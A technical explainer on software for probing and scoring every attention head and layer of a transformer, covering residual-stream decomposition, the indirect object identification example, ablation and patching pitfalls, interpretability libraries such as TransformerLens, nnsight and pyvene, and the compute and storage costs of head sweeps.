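# Software for probing and scoring every attention head and layer of a transformer

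## What a sweep over heads and layers measures

A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. It computes these scores through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. The attention sublayer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel.

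Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, often want to know which parts carry a piece of information or cause a behaviour. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model on which they do much of their testing, has 12 layers of 12 heads. A person could inspect all 144 heads one by one, but larger models have too many for this. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, mention potentially thousands of heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons. They also point out that many heads are active only on certain inputs, so a person who inspects a head on the wrong sentence learns nothing about it.

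In a sweep, software computes the same score for every component of a chosen kind. In GPT-2 small, the components might be the 144 heads, the 12 MLPs, or the 13 places between layers where the model's running state is available. The output is a grid of numbers. The meaning of a large number depends on how the software accessed the model's internals and what the score measures.

### The residual stream and the output of one head

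The running state is the residual stream: one vector for each token position, with 768 entries in GPT-2 small. It starts as the embedding of the token and its position. Every head and every MLP then reads the stream and adds a vector of its own to it. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) put it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the stream at any depth is simply the sum of all earlier outputs and the original embedding. For one position, after the last layer,

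$$x^{\text{final}} = x^{0} + \sum_{l}\Big(\sum_{h} o^{\,l,h} + m^{\,l}\Big)$$

where $o^{\,l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ and $m^{\,l}$ is the output of that layer's MLP.

Scoring components one at a time makes sense largely because the model's final vector is a sum of the outputs of the heads, the MLPs and the embedding. The model multiplies this vector by an unembedding matrix to get its logits, and matrix multiplication distributes over a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) can therefore write each logit as a sum of separate contributions from these components. However, real models rescale the final vector before that multiplication (layer normalisation), and the scale depends on the whole sum. The split is therefore exact only if the scale is held fixed at its value in that run.

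A head produces its output in three steps. It computes a value vector from the residual stream at each position $j$. It then forms a weighted average of those values, using attention weights $A_{ij}$ that set how much position $i$ takes from position $j$; interpretability software usually labels the result $z$. Finally it multiplies $z$ by its own part of the layer's output matrix $W_O$:

$$v_j = W_V\,x_j, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad o_i = W_O^{h}\,z_i$$

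In GPT-2 small, each head's $z$ has 64 entries. Ordinary model code joins the twelve $z$ vectors into one row of 768 entries and multiplies it by $W_O$ once, so it never computes $o_i$ for a single head. Elhage and colleagues show that if you cut $W_O$ into twelve blocks, one per head, then multiplying each $z$ by its own block and adding the twelve results gives the same output.

Software reaches an activation through a hook, a function that the researcher attaches to a point in the model and that reads or changes the activation passing through. A hook that sets entries 0 to 63 of the attention layer's output to zero does not isolate head 0, because the multiplication by $W_O$ has already mixed all twelve heads into every entry. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared it with a hook placed before $W_O$.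 On a simple word-copying task, the two versions gave scores with a correlation of 0.057 over the 144 heads, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The misplaced hook does not cause a crash, and the resulting grid looks normal.

### The running example: indirect object identification

A sweep needs a behaviour to score. The best-studied one, indirect object identification (IOI), comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small continues text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next token is "Mary", the indirect object, while "John", the subject, is a plausible wrong answer.

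The sentence above is a clean input. A corrupted input keeps the sentence's form but removes the information that determines the answer. Wang and colleagues use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so no single name is the right answer. Comparing activations on the two sentences separates what depends on the names from what depends on the sentence being in English or about a store.

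Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Over 100,000 sentences the mean difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on this task, probably because accuracy there requires the right name to beat every other token in the vocabulary. A graded measure also suits a sweep better than accuracy does. Huang's copying task started at 99.5% accuracy, and at that level intervening on a head can lower the model's confidence considerably without changing any answer.

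Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour back from the logits and arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. Three of the classes recur throughout the later literature. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.)

- Name mover heads, 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name into the output.
- Negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the score of the name they attend to.
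- S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, attend to the second "John" and write a signal that turns the name movers' attention away from that name.

It is unclear why a model would have heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads let the model hedge and avoid a high loss when it is wrong.

Other researchers have reproduced these roles fairly well. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) ran a sweep in *MURANO*, a software framework for such experiments. The sweep replaced each head's output at the last position with the output from a corrupted sentence (a form of activation patching). Of the 144 heads, patching the three name movers lowered the logit difference most, and patching the two negative name movers raised it most. The results for the S-inhibition heads were less consistent. Patching their influence on the name movers' attention lowered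 the logit difference through heads 9.9 and 10.0 but raised it slightly through head 9.6.

### Ablation, and what to put in a head's place

Patching swaps in an activation from a chosen partner sentence. Ablation tries to remove a component altogether, but the network cannot run without some value in its place, so the researcher has to supply one. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input.

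Wang and colleagues replaced head outputs with zeros and got noisy results. They attribute the noise to zero being an arbitrary value, while later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant offset. They switched to the mean output over corrupted sentences built from the same template, which removes the names but keeps the grammar.

How much a given replacement removes is harder to say than the word "ablation" suggests. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure it on a scale. Take a component's activation on a prompt and on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and call the midpoint $m$ and the difference, partner minus original, $\Delta$. Setting the activation to $v$ then gives a dose

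$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

which is $+1$ for the untouched model, $0$ at the neutral midpoint and $-1$ at the partner's value. Suppose the two activations are 6 and 5. Zero ablation gives a dose of $-11$, eleven times as far from neutral as anything the two prompts produce. With activations of 1 and $-1$ the same zero lands exactly on neutral. The person running the sweep wrote the same line of code in both cases.

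### Decodable, contributing, necessary

People ask three different things of a component, and it is easy to answer one and report another.

A label is *decodable* from an activation if it can be read off, which researchers usually test by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations. A component *contributes* if its output pushes the model towards the answer when the model runs normally. Attribution scores and patching estimate this. A component is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes head ablation as removing a head, measuring the change in performance, and inferring necessity from that change.

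Different sweeps can give very different results on the same model. Consider a hypothetical model with four heads that chooses between "Mary" and "John", where each name is right on half of the prompts. The copying head writes the right name and gives a logit difference of 2. The backup head writes the right name at full strength if it is missing from the residual stream and writes nothing otherwise. The unread head also computes the right name, but writes it in a direction that no later component or logit depends on. The constant head writes the same vector on every prompt, and the copying and backup heads need that vector to attend to names at all.

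| Head | Is the right name decodable from its output? | Does it push towards the right name? | Does zeroing it alone break the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Yes | Yes, by 2 | No, the backup head takes over |
| Backup | No | No | No |
| Unread | Yes | No | No |
| Constant | No | No, its output is the same for both names | Yes, the difference falls to 0 |

A probe sweep identifies the copying head and the unread head, a contribution sweep identifies the copying head, and an ablation sweep identifies the constant head. None of them identifies the backup head. Mean ablation also misses the constant head, because it replaces the head's output with its mean, which is what the head usually outputs anyway.

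Real models have many heads whose output later components use little or not at all. Elhage and colleagues note that information in the residual stream stays there until some component deletes it, so a probe can pick it up many layers after its last use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that later layers may never use what a probe decodes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures this in a model that judges statements true or false. Ablating internal features that both a truth probe and the model relied on flipped the verdict on 13 to 27% of statements. Ablating features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but most of what the probe picked up made little difference to the output.

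*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies a vision transformer that counts objects. It reports that some middle-layer activations affected the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. The count was easy to read from some last-layer activations, but these no longer affected anything.

Whether a model appears to use a piece of information can depend on where one removes it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a small model whose residual stream held information about bracket nesting that a probe could read. Removing the probe's directions from the residual stream had a negligible effect on behaviour, but removing them from the vectors that set the attention weights reduced attention to the relevant bracket by about 0.8 to 0.9.

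The name movers are the classic case of heads that contribute without being necessary. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that it changed by 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw it rise slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Yet these same heads topped the sweep. The results differ because the sweep froze every other head at its clean output, so none could compensate for the loss, while the ablation let the other heads respond.

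Wang and colleagues found eight heads, which they named backup name movers, that take over the copying once the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues measured that removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They describe the backups as dormant until needed. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that compensating components oppose the signal all along and that ablation only releases this opposition; seven of the ten IOI heads they could test behaved this way. On either account, a sweep that removes one head at a time understates how much the heads matter.

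Ablating heads one at a time can greatly understate their importance. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports an experiment in which ablating four heads individually lowered accuracy from 0.843 to 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596. Ablating all four together lowered it to 0.151, while ablating four other heads from the same layer barely changed it (0.847). Someone who saw only the single-head scores would have dismissed the first head's 0.012 drop as noise.

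A large drop can also mislead, because the model may need the head for every task. Ablating the top five heads in Huang's corrected sweep affected word copying far more than ablating random sets of five. Four of these heads are in the first two layers, where damage spreads to all later computation, and ablating all five also hurt the model on arithmetic. The extra harm to copying was not statistically significant in the main run (p = 0.078) or in a larger one (p = 0.274). Huang therefore claims that the five heads affect copying, but not that copying is their specific function.

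## How libraries reach inside a model

Most open-weight language models run on PyTorch, and researchers usually load them through Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code and weights. PyTorch builds a model out of nested modules. Each layer is a module, its attention sublayer is a module inside that, and most matrix multiplications are modules inside the sublayers. Users can attach a function called a hook to any module. PyTorch calls the hook with the module's input just before the module runs, or with its output just after. If the hook returns a new tensor (an array of numbers), the model uses it in place of the original.

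This is already enough to ablate a single head. In Hugging Face's GPT-2, the module `c_proj` multiplies the twelve joined $z$ vectors by $W_O$, so a hook on its input sees the heads while they are still separate. The following code zeroes head 9.9, one of the name movers:

```python
def zero_head(module, inputs):
    z = inputs[0].clone()            # [batch, position, 768]
    z[..., 9*64 : 10*64] = 0         # the 64 entries of head 9
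    return (z,)

c_proj = model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj
handle = c_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(zero_head)
logits = model(**tokens).logits
handle.remove()
```

Head 9 corresponds to entries 576 to 639 of the 768. An ablation sweep loops over layers and heads, ablating one head at a time and recording the logit difference for each.

The code does not carry over to other models, though. In Llama, the layers are under a different path, the output projection has a different name, and the heads are wider. A more basic limit is that PyTorch hooks fire only where a module begins or ends. Attention modules usually compute the scores, the softmax and the weighted average of the values in ordinary code rather than in submodules, so a hook cannot capture the attention pattern $A$ unless the module returns it. Interpretability libraries exist largely to get around these two limits, and they do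 so in quite different ways.

### Rewriting the model with named hook points

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and finding that open-source tools could run and train models but did little to help people look inside them. The TransformerLens README traces the library's core features to Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah built.

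Versions 1 and 2 centre on a class named HookedTransformer. It is a complete second implementation of the transformer, into which the library copies a model's published weights. Since the developers control every line of it, they can put a module boundary wherever a researcher might want one. They do this with hook points, which TransformerLens' *The Hook System* defines as identity modules at named positions. A hook point returns its input unchanged, and its only purpose is to give a hook somewhere to attach. In outline, leaving out biases and masking, the attention layer looks like this:

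```
q, k, v = hook_q(x W_Q), hook_k(x W_K), hook_v(x W_V)
scores  = hook_attn_scores(q · k / sqrt(64))
A       = hook_pattern(softmax(scores))
z       = hook_z(A v)                # [batch, position, head, 64]
output  = sum over heads of z W_O
```

Here $z$ has a separate axis for heads, so users can select a head without counting entries. A full patching sweep over GPT-2 small takes about a dozen lines of code. The code below stores the activations from a corrupted sentence, then runs the clean sentence 144 times, patching one head at the last position each time.

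```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
_, corrupted = model.run_with_cache(corrupted_prompt)
grid = torch.zeros(12, 12)

for layer in range(12):
    name = f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z"
    for head in range(12):
        def patch(z, hook):
            z[:, -1, head] = corrupted[name][:, -1, head]
            return z
        logits = model.run_with_hooks(clean_prompt, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)])
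        grid[layer, head] = logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]
```

`run_with_cache` returns the logits and an activation cache, a dictionary that stores every activation under the name of its hook point. A name filter can restrict the cache to the activations the researcher needs. `run_with_hooks` attaches `patch`, runs the model once and then removes `patch`. In this loop, later heads can respond to the change, whereas they stayed frozen in the MURANO sweep of the same task.

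Automatic removal matters in a sweep because TransformerLens also lets users attach hooks by hand, and those stay in place until someone removes them. A leftover hook on head 9.8 would still be changing the model when the loop reached head 9.9. The code would run without crashing, but every later score would reflect the effects of changing two or more heads at once.

The design's weakness is the second implementation. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Jonah Larson (2026), the library's primary maintainer since February 2026, describes adding new models as the worst difficulty with the first two versions. Developers had to fit every architecture into the one shared implementation, any departure from Hugging Face's code was a possible bug, and support lagged behind the models people wanted to study. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families at its release.

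### Wrapping the original model

TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, introduced a new class, TransformerBridge, which keeps Hugging Face's own model and adds hook points around its parts. According to Larson, it covered 48 architectures and 9,000 models at launch. The older class, HookedTransformer, still works in version 3 but is deprecated.

The library first loads the Hugging Face model and picks an architecture adapter for it. The adapter maps the model's parts onto a small standard set: embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and block. The library then wraps each part, adding hook points at its input and output, and registers the hook points' names.

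The adapter sometimes has to supply structure that the model lacks. The library's API reference, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*, gives the example of OPT, a family of models from Meta. OPT has no MLP module, only two linear layers directly in the block, so the adapter adds a placeholder so that users can still write `mlp.in` and `mlp.out`. GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values with one large matrix, which the bridge splits into three so that each has its own hook points.

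Zeroing head 9.9 through the bridge looks familiar:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")

def zero_head(z, hook):              # [batch, position, head, 64]
    z[:, :, 9, :] = 0
    return z

logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    prompt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.o.hook_in", zero_head)])
```

`o.hook_in` refers to the input of the output projection, the same place the plain PyTorch hook used. Old names such as `hook_z` still work as aliases, and according to the TransformerLens migration guide, the change mostly involves a new loading call.

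Printing tensor shapes is worthwhile before reusing an old script for work on heads, because a hook with the same name may return a different tensor. In HookedTransformer, `hook_result` held each head's separate contribution to the residual stream. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `hook_result` with a single vector per position, so the heads are already summed. The same page describes `attn.hook_out` both as the attention layer's output and as the mid-layer residual stream, after attention, which are different vectors. The API reference places the mid-layer stream at `ln2.hook_in`, the input to the normalisation before the MLP, which is correct for GPT-2-style blocks. In Pythia and GPT-J, attention and the MLP read the same stream in parallel, so there is no mid-layer stream to hook.

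Larson's contrast between wrapping and reimplementing is also not clear-cut, because TransformerLens still maintains its own version of attention, the part that head-level work depends on most, though no longer of the whole model. The basic attention wrapper passes its input to Hugging Face's module and returns the result, with hook points only at the two ends, so it cannot expose the attention scores or the pattern. For models with rotary position embeddings, such as Gemma 3, the bridge therefore recomputes attention step by step, with hook points before and after the softmax. It does the same for models with ALiBi, another way of encoding position, and for DeepSeek's attention. An adapter can switch this off and keep the native attention code, presumably losing the inner hook points.

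Gated MLPs, the kind in Llama and Gemma, involve a similar compromise. Their inner hook points fire only in the bridge's compatibility mode with processed weights. Otherwise, Hugging Face's MLP runs as a single step, and hooks can't reach the values computed inside it.

nnsight wraps models too, but asks the researcher to use the names that a model already has. It accepts any PyTorch module. The same ablation becomes:

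```python
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(prompt):
    z = model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj.input   # [batch, position, 768]
    z[..., 9*64 : 10*64] = 0
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

Although this looks like ordinary Python, nnsight interleaves the code inside the `with` block with the model's forward pass. When the code requests the input of `c_proj`, it pauses until the model reaches that module, then receives the actual tensor. Any change to the tensor takes effect before the model continues. Only values marked with `.save()` remain after the block ends. The forward pass runs from the first layer to the last, so requests must follow that order. A block that has read layer 9 cannot then read layer 3, because layer 3 has already run.

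To reach values between modules without rewriting the model, researchers can use nnsight's `.source`, which exposes the individual operations in a module's code. They still have to read that code and find the right operation. The trace above doesn't identify heads either, so writing the slice required knowing how GPT-2 lays out its 768 entries.

nnsight has some other features that matter for sweeps. Several prompts can share one forward pass, each with its own block of code that sees only its own rows. The same trace can also run on NDIF, a remote service that hosts models too large for most researchers' machines, if the user adds `remote=True`.

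nnsight leaves the naming problem alone. The last layer is `model.transformer.h[-1]` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers[-1]` in Llama, so a script for one fails on the other. nnterp is a thin package on top of nnsight that renames the modules of different architectures to a single scheme. With it, the same lines read the residual stream after layer 9 in either model:

```python
with model.trace(prompt):
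    stream = model.layers_output[9].save()
```

nnterp standardises only the names for the outputs of layers, attention sublayers and MLPs, and leaves Hugging Face's computation unchanged. Users still have to split attention sublayers into heads themselves, and the developers plan to add access to queries, keys and values.

### Declaring the intervention in advance

With the libraries above, an intervention is a piece of code that runs in the middle of the forward pass. pyvene, a library from Stanford's natural language processing group, takes a description instead. The researcher lists where to intervene and what to do there, and the library turns the list into hooks. In pseudocode:

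```
config = { layer:     9,
           component: head outputs, before W_O,
           unit:      head 9,
           action:    swap in the value from the source prompt }

wrapped = wrap(model, config)
logits  = wrapped(base = clean_prompt, source = corrupted_prompt)
```

pyvene has a table for each supported architecture that maps component names to modules. The entry for head outputs gives the module to hook, whether to take its input or its output, and how to split the tensor into heads. The library runs the source prompt and collects the value, then runs the base prompt and swaps the value in.

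Because pyvene stores the description of an intervention as data, a researcher can save it, send it to a colleague or generate 144 variants in a loop. An action can also have trainable parameters. pyvene can learn which direction in an activation carries a piece of information, then swap only that direction between two prompts, which is awkward to build from bare hooks. Anything outside pyvene's set of components and actions is awkward to add, whereas in TransformerLens or nnsight it would take a few more lines of Python.

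TDHook, a smaller framework, reached version 0.3.0 in September (tdhook, 2026). It stores activations in TensorDict, PyTorch's container for named tensors, and targets models made of several parts, including vision models and reinforcement-learning agents. It has less built-in support for transformers than the other frameworks.

### Why a head is harder to reach than a layer

In practically every transformer, the residual stream between two layers is the output of one module and the input of the next, so a hook can read it with little knowledge of the architecture. A head is usually not a module, and because $W_O$ mixes the heads, software has to read their outputs just before that multiplication. In the examples above, `hook_z`, `o.hook_in` and the input of `c_proj` all refer to this point.

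The software multiplies $z$ by the head's block of $W_O$ to get the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. TransformerLens provides $W_O$ already split by head, while researchers using nnsight or plain PyTorch have to split it themselves.

#### Fused attention kernels

The attention pattern is harder to get than $z$. The straightforward way to compute attention, which Hugging Face calls "eager", builds a table of scores for each head, with one entry for every pair of positions. It then applies the softmax to the table and multiplies the result by the values. The table grows with the square of the text's length, and moving it in and out of GPU memory is slow.

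Fused kernels such as FlashAttention do the whole calculation in a single GPU program and never store the table. For position $i$, the kernel goes through the earlier positions in blocks. It keeps only three things as it goes: the largest score so far, $\mu$; a running total, $\ell$; and a running weighted sum of values, $a$. When it reaches a new block $B$ with scores $s_{ij}$, it updates them:

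$$\mu' = \max\Big(\mu,\ \max_{j \in B} s_{ij}\Big)$$

$$\ell' = e^{\mu-\mu'}\,\ell + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_{ij}-\mu'}, \qquad a' = e^{\mu-\mu'}\,a + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_{ij}-\mu'}\,v_j$$

After the last block, $z_i = a/\ell$. The attention weight on position $j$ would be $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}-\mu}/\ell$, but this requires the final values of $\mu$ and $\ell$, and the kernel has discarded the earlier scores by the time it has them.

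A fused kernel therefore still computes the correct $z$ for every head, apart from rounding, so an ablation sweep that needs only $z$ can use one. A search for heads that attend from the last position to "Mary" needs the attention pattern, as does any experiment that edits the pattern. Both have to run on eager code or recompute the pattern separately from the queries and keys. TransformerLens forces eager attention on models that the bridge loads, so that hooks can capture scores and patterns. nnsight lets the user choose, but on a fused model `.source` shows only a single call to the kernel, so the user can't read the pattern there.

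#### Shared keys and values

In GPT-2, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory during generation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set.

The $z$ vectors remain separate, so a sweep over them still gives 32 scores per layer, while a sweep over the values gives only 8. If someone runs GPT-2 code on this model and replaces the value vector of "head 5", the change affects heads 20 to 23 together. Python raises no error until the loop reaches index 8. TransformerLens keeps the two counts separate, with one entry per shared set in its key and value weights and one per head in its query weights.

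DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention differs further from the GPT-2 layout. It first compresses the information for keys and values into a smaller shared vector, so the model has no ordinary $W_K$ or $W_V$ for a library to return. The TransformerLens bridge has hook points at the intermediate stages and still provides $z$, but not the standard query, key and value matrices.

Some models, such as Mamba-2, have no attention heads. Mamba-2 is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens. It divides its work into parallel units that are also called heads. TransformerLens can use cached activations to reconstruct a matrix for each head, showing how much every position draws on every earlier one. The matrix is as large as an attention pattern, and the developers advise using it on texts of up to about 2,000 tokens.

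### Plugging into a fast inference engine

Hugging Face's code is slow for large models and long outputs. Organisations that serve models to many users run them on inference engines such as vLLM, which is popular and open source. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) points out that vLLM is fast but offers no way to read or change attention, heads or activations. Several projects have since tried to add this access.

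vLLM-Lens, a plug-in that Alan Cooney developed and the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2026, lets a user ask for activations in the same call that asks for text:

```python
params = SamplingParams(
    max_tokens=1,
    extra_args={"output_residual_stream": [9]})
result = llm.generate(prompt, params)
```

vLLM-Lens' *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* explains how the request reaches the model. The plug-in intercepts the call and sets up PyTorch hooks in vLLM's worker processes, usually one process per GPU. Each hook then has a bookkeeping problem, because vLLM packs tokens from many separate requests into one forward pass. It solves this with a list of boundaries that vLLM keeps. If the boundaries are 0, 14, 20 and 41, the second request owns rows 14 to 19. The hook copies those rows to ordinary memory and compresses them, and the plug-in attaches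 them to the response. It can also add a vector to the residual stream for one request without affecting the others in the same pass.

vLLM-Lens has no equivalent call for head 9.9. At release, it worked only with the residual stream, and anyone who wants another hook has to edit its source code. Its documentation recommends nnsight or TransformerLens for more flexibility.

Part of the difficulty is that engines divide heads between GPUs. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so the engine splits its matrices over several, an arrangement known as tensor parallelism. It splits attention by head. With 32 heads on four GPUs, the first computes heads 0 to 7, the second computes heads 8 to 15, and so on. Each GPU multiplies its own $z$ vectors by its own blocks of $W_O$, and the GPUs then add their partial results together:

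$$\text{attention output}_i = \sum_{g=0}^{3}\ \sum_{h=8g}^{8g+7} W_O^{h}\, z_i^{h}$$

When vLLM splits a layer's 32 attention heads across four GPUs, it adds the GPUs' partial outputs together, so every GPU then holds the same complete vector. vLLM-Lens can therefore read the residual stream from the first GPU alone. To read head 17 (numbering from zero), however, a hook would have to run on the third GPU and take the second of its eight heads. A sweep over all heads would have to collect tensors from four processes and put them back in order. TransformerLens avoids this when it spreads a model over several GPUs because it relies on Hugging Face's device map, which normally places each whole layer on a single GPU and so keeps its heads together.

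Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, released its own engine on 31 August 2026. According to *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026), the engine runs on vLLM by default and can read and write at 34 standard hook points, which have the same names across architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Some of these points are for models with several parallel residual streams. In one of Lin's examples, a user requests access to `resid_post`, the residual stream after a layer, and to the attention points.

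So interp-engine reaches more than the residual stream, but it is less clear whether it reaches single heads, because Lin does not say which of the 34 points keep heads separate. An attention point could hold a separate $z$ for each head or the layer's summed output. A researcher planning a head sweep can check the tensor's shape first to see which it holds.

Other plug-ins give direct access to attention. vLLM Hook exposes attention patterns and attention heads, among other internals, for analysis. vLLM (2026) describes glassbox, which replaces vLLM's attention code with its own and has an option for choosing heads. Normally vLLM records the GPU operations of a forward pass and replays them without running the Python code again, so a Python hook would not fire during a replay. The command that starts glassbox includes `--enforce-eager`, which turns this recording off. The setting is easy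 to confuse with Hugging Face's eager attention, but it does not make a fused kernel store the attention pattern.

The table gives the versions behind these descriptions and the route to a single head in each.

| Software | Version | Route to one head's output |
|---|---|---|
| HookedTransformer | TransformerLens 1 and 2 | Named hook point, `hook_z` |
| TransformerBridge | TransformerLens 3.0 | Named hook point, `o.hook_in` |
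| nnsight | 0.8.4 | Slice of the output projection's input |
| vLLM-Lens | 1.1.0 | None without editing the source |
| interp-engine | 1 | Unclear from Lin's announcement |

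## What a sweep costs in time, memory and storage

Reading all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes one forward pass, but patching them one at a time takes 144. On large models, this difference can mean a sweep takes days instead of minutes, and it usually matters more than the choice of library.

### Counting the passes

In a forward pass, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token. With $P$ parameters, that makes about $2P$ operations per token, plus some extra for attention on long texts. A backward pass, which computes gradients, costs about the same again if it needs gradients only for the activations, and about twice as much if it also computes them for the weights. With the weights frozen, a sweep over $N$ prompts of $T$ tokens therefore costs about

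$$C \approx 2PNT\,(n_f + n_b)$$

operations, where $n_f$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of forward and backward passes per prompt.

Hooks can read every component during the same pass because reading an activation doesn't change the rest of the computation. An intervention, however, changes everything downstream. If one pass patches heads 9.9 and 9.6 together, the new logit difference reflects both changes, and the researcher can't tell from it how much each head contributed. Each head therefore needs its own pass, and the clean and corrupted runs add two more.

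| Sweep | Passes per prompt | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every head | 1 forward | 1 | 1 |
| Score every head by gradients | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 | 3 |
| Patch each head | 2 + number of heads | 146 | 5,122 |
| Patch each pair of heads | 2 + number of pairs | 10,298 | 13.1 million |

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each. One pass over 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens takes about $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or three minutes on hardware that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. Patching every head, one at a time, on the same prompts would take nearly eleven days.

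Researchers seldom patch on that much text. With 100 prompts of 20 tokens, which is closer to an IOI experiment, the same calculation gives about an hour, though the sweep will usually take longer because small batches rarely use a GPU fully. Sweeping every pair of heads is still impractical, at more than 100 days, even though testing heads together is the obvious way to find the backup heads that single-head sweeps miss.

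### What to store

A sweep that only reads is cheap to compute, but it can fill a disk. Llama 3.1 70B has a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. At 2 bytes a number, storing the stream after each of its 80 layers takes

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \approx 1.31\ \text{MB}$$

per token. For the 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens, that comes to 671 GB. Keeping only the last token of each prompt reduces it to 1.3 GB.

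| Stored for 1,000 prompts | Every token | Last token only |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after each layer | 671 GB | 1.3 GB |
| $z$ for every head | 671 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Full-width output of every head | 42.9 TB | 84 GB |
| Attention pattern of every head | 2.7 TB | 5.2 GB |

The first two rows match because each layer's 64 heads have 128 entries each, and 64 × 128 is 8,192. The third row is 64 times larger because every head's output $o = W_O^h z$ has the full 8,192 entries. Storing $o$ adds no information, since it can be recomputed from $z$ and $W_O^h$. All 80 $W_O$ matrices take 10.7 GB in total, and the same copy can be used for every prompt.

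Storing each head's full-width output instead of its $z$ vector multiplies the space needed by the model's width divided by the head size. This ratio equals the number of heads only if the combined length of the heads' $z$ vectors equals the model's width. That isn't true of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 16 heads of size 128 and a residual stream 1,024 wide. Its $z$ vectors together take twice as much space as the stream, and its full-width outputs take eight times as much as $z$.

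Attention patterns soon outgrow everything else on long prompts. For GPT-2 small at 1,024 tokens, they take

$$144 \times 1{,}024^2 \times 2 \approx 302\ \text{MB}$$

per prompt, against 19 MB for all the $z$ vectors. Patterns take up more space than $z$ as soon as the prompt has more tokens than a head has entries, which here means 64. Almost half of the stored numbers are zeros, because no token can attend to a later one.

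Storage is the main burden at the largest scale. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting one layer's residual stream from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, over 3 billion tokens. The data took up about 33 TB after compression. The model has 61 layers, so the same data for all of them would take up about 2,000 TB.

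### Moving activations off the GPU

Activations start out in GPU memory, which is small, so researchers have to copy any they want to keep to the computer's main memory. A simple hook copies the tensor and pauses the model until the copy finishes.

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured the overhead of capturing activations. They ran three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on an H100 GPU, with seven hooks per layer on activations such as queries, keys, values and MLP outputs. Plain PyTorch hooks added 47% overhead on average, nnsight added 62%, and their own software, DMI-Lib, added 3.6%. DMI-Lib quickly copies each tensor into a reserved buffer on the GPU, and a separate thread moves the data to main memory while the model keeps running. Goodfire uses much the same arrangement.

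Even this design was slow when the hooks included attention patterns. With 325 hooks, its overhead was 575 to 726%, compared with 807% for PyTorch hooks. The GPU produced data faster than its link to main memory could carry it, and a larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. DMI-Lib can skip some prompts when the link is full, which cut the overhead from 692% to 56% in one test but leaves some data missing.

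For a head search, it is usually better to shrink the data before it leaves the GPU. For example, a search for heads that attend from the last position to "Mary" needs only one number per head for each prompt. A hook can keep that number and discard the rest of the attention pattern.

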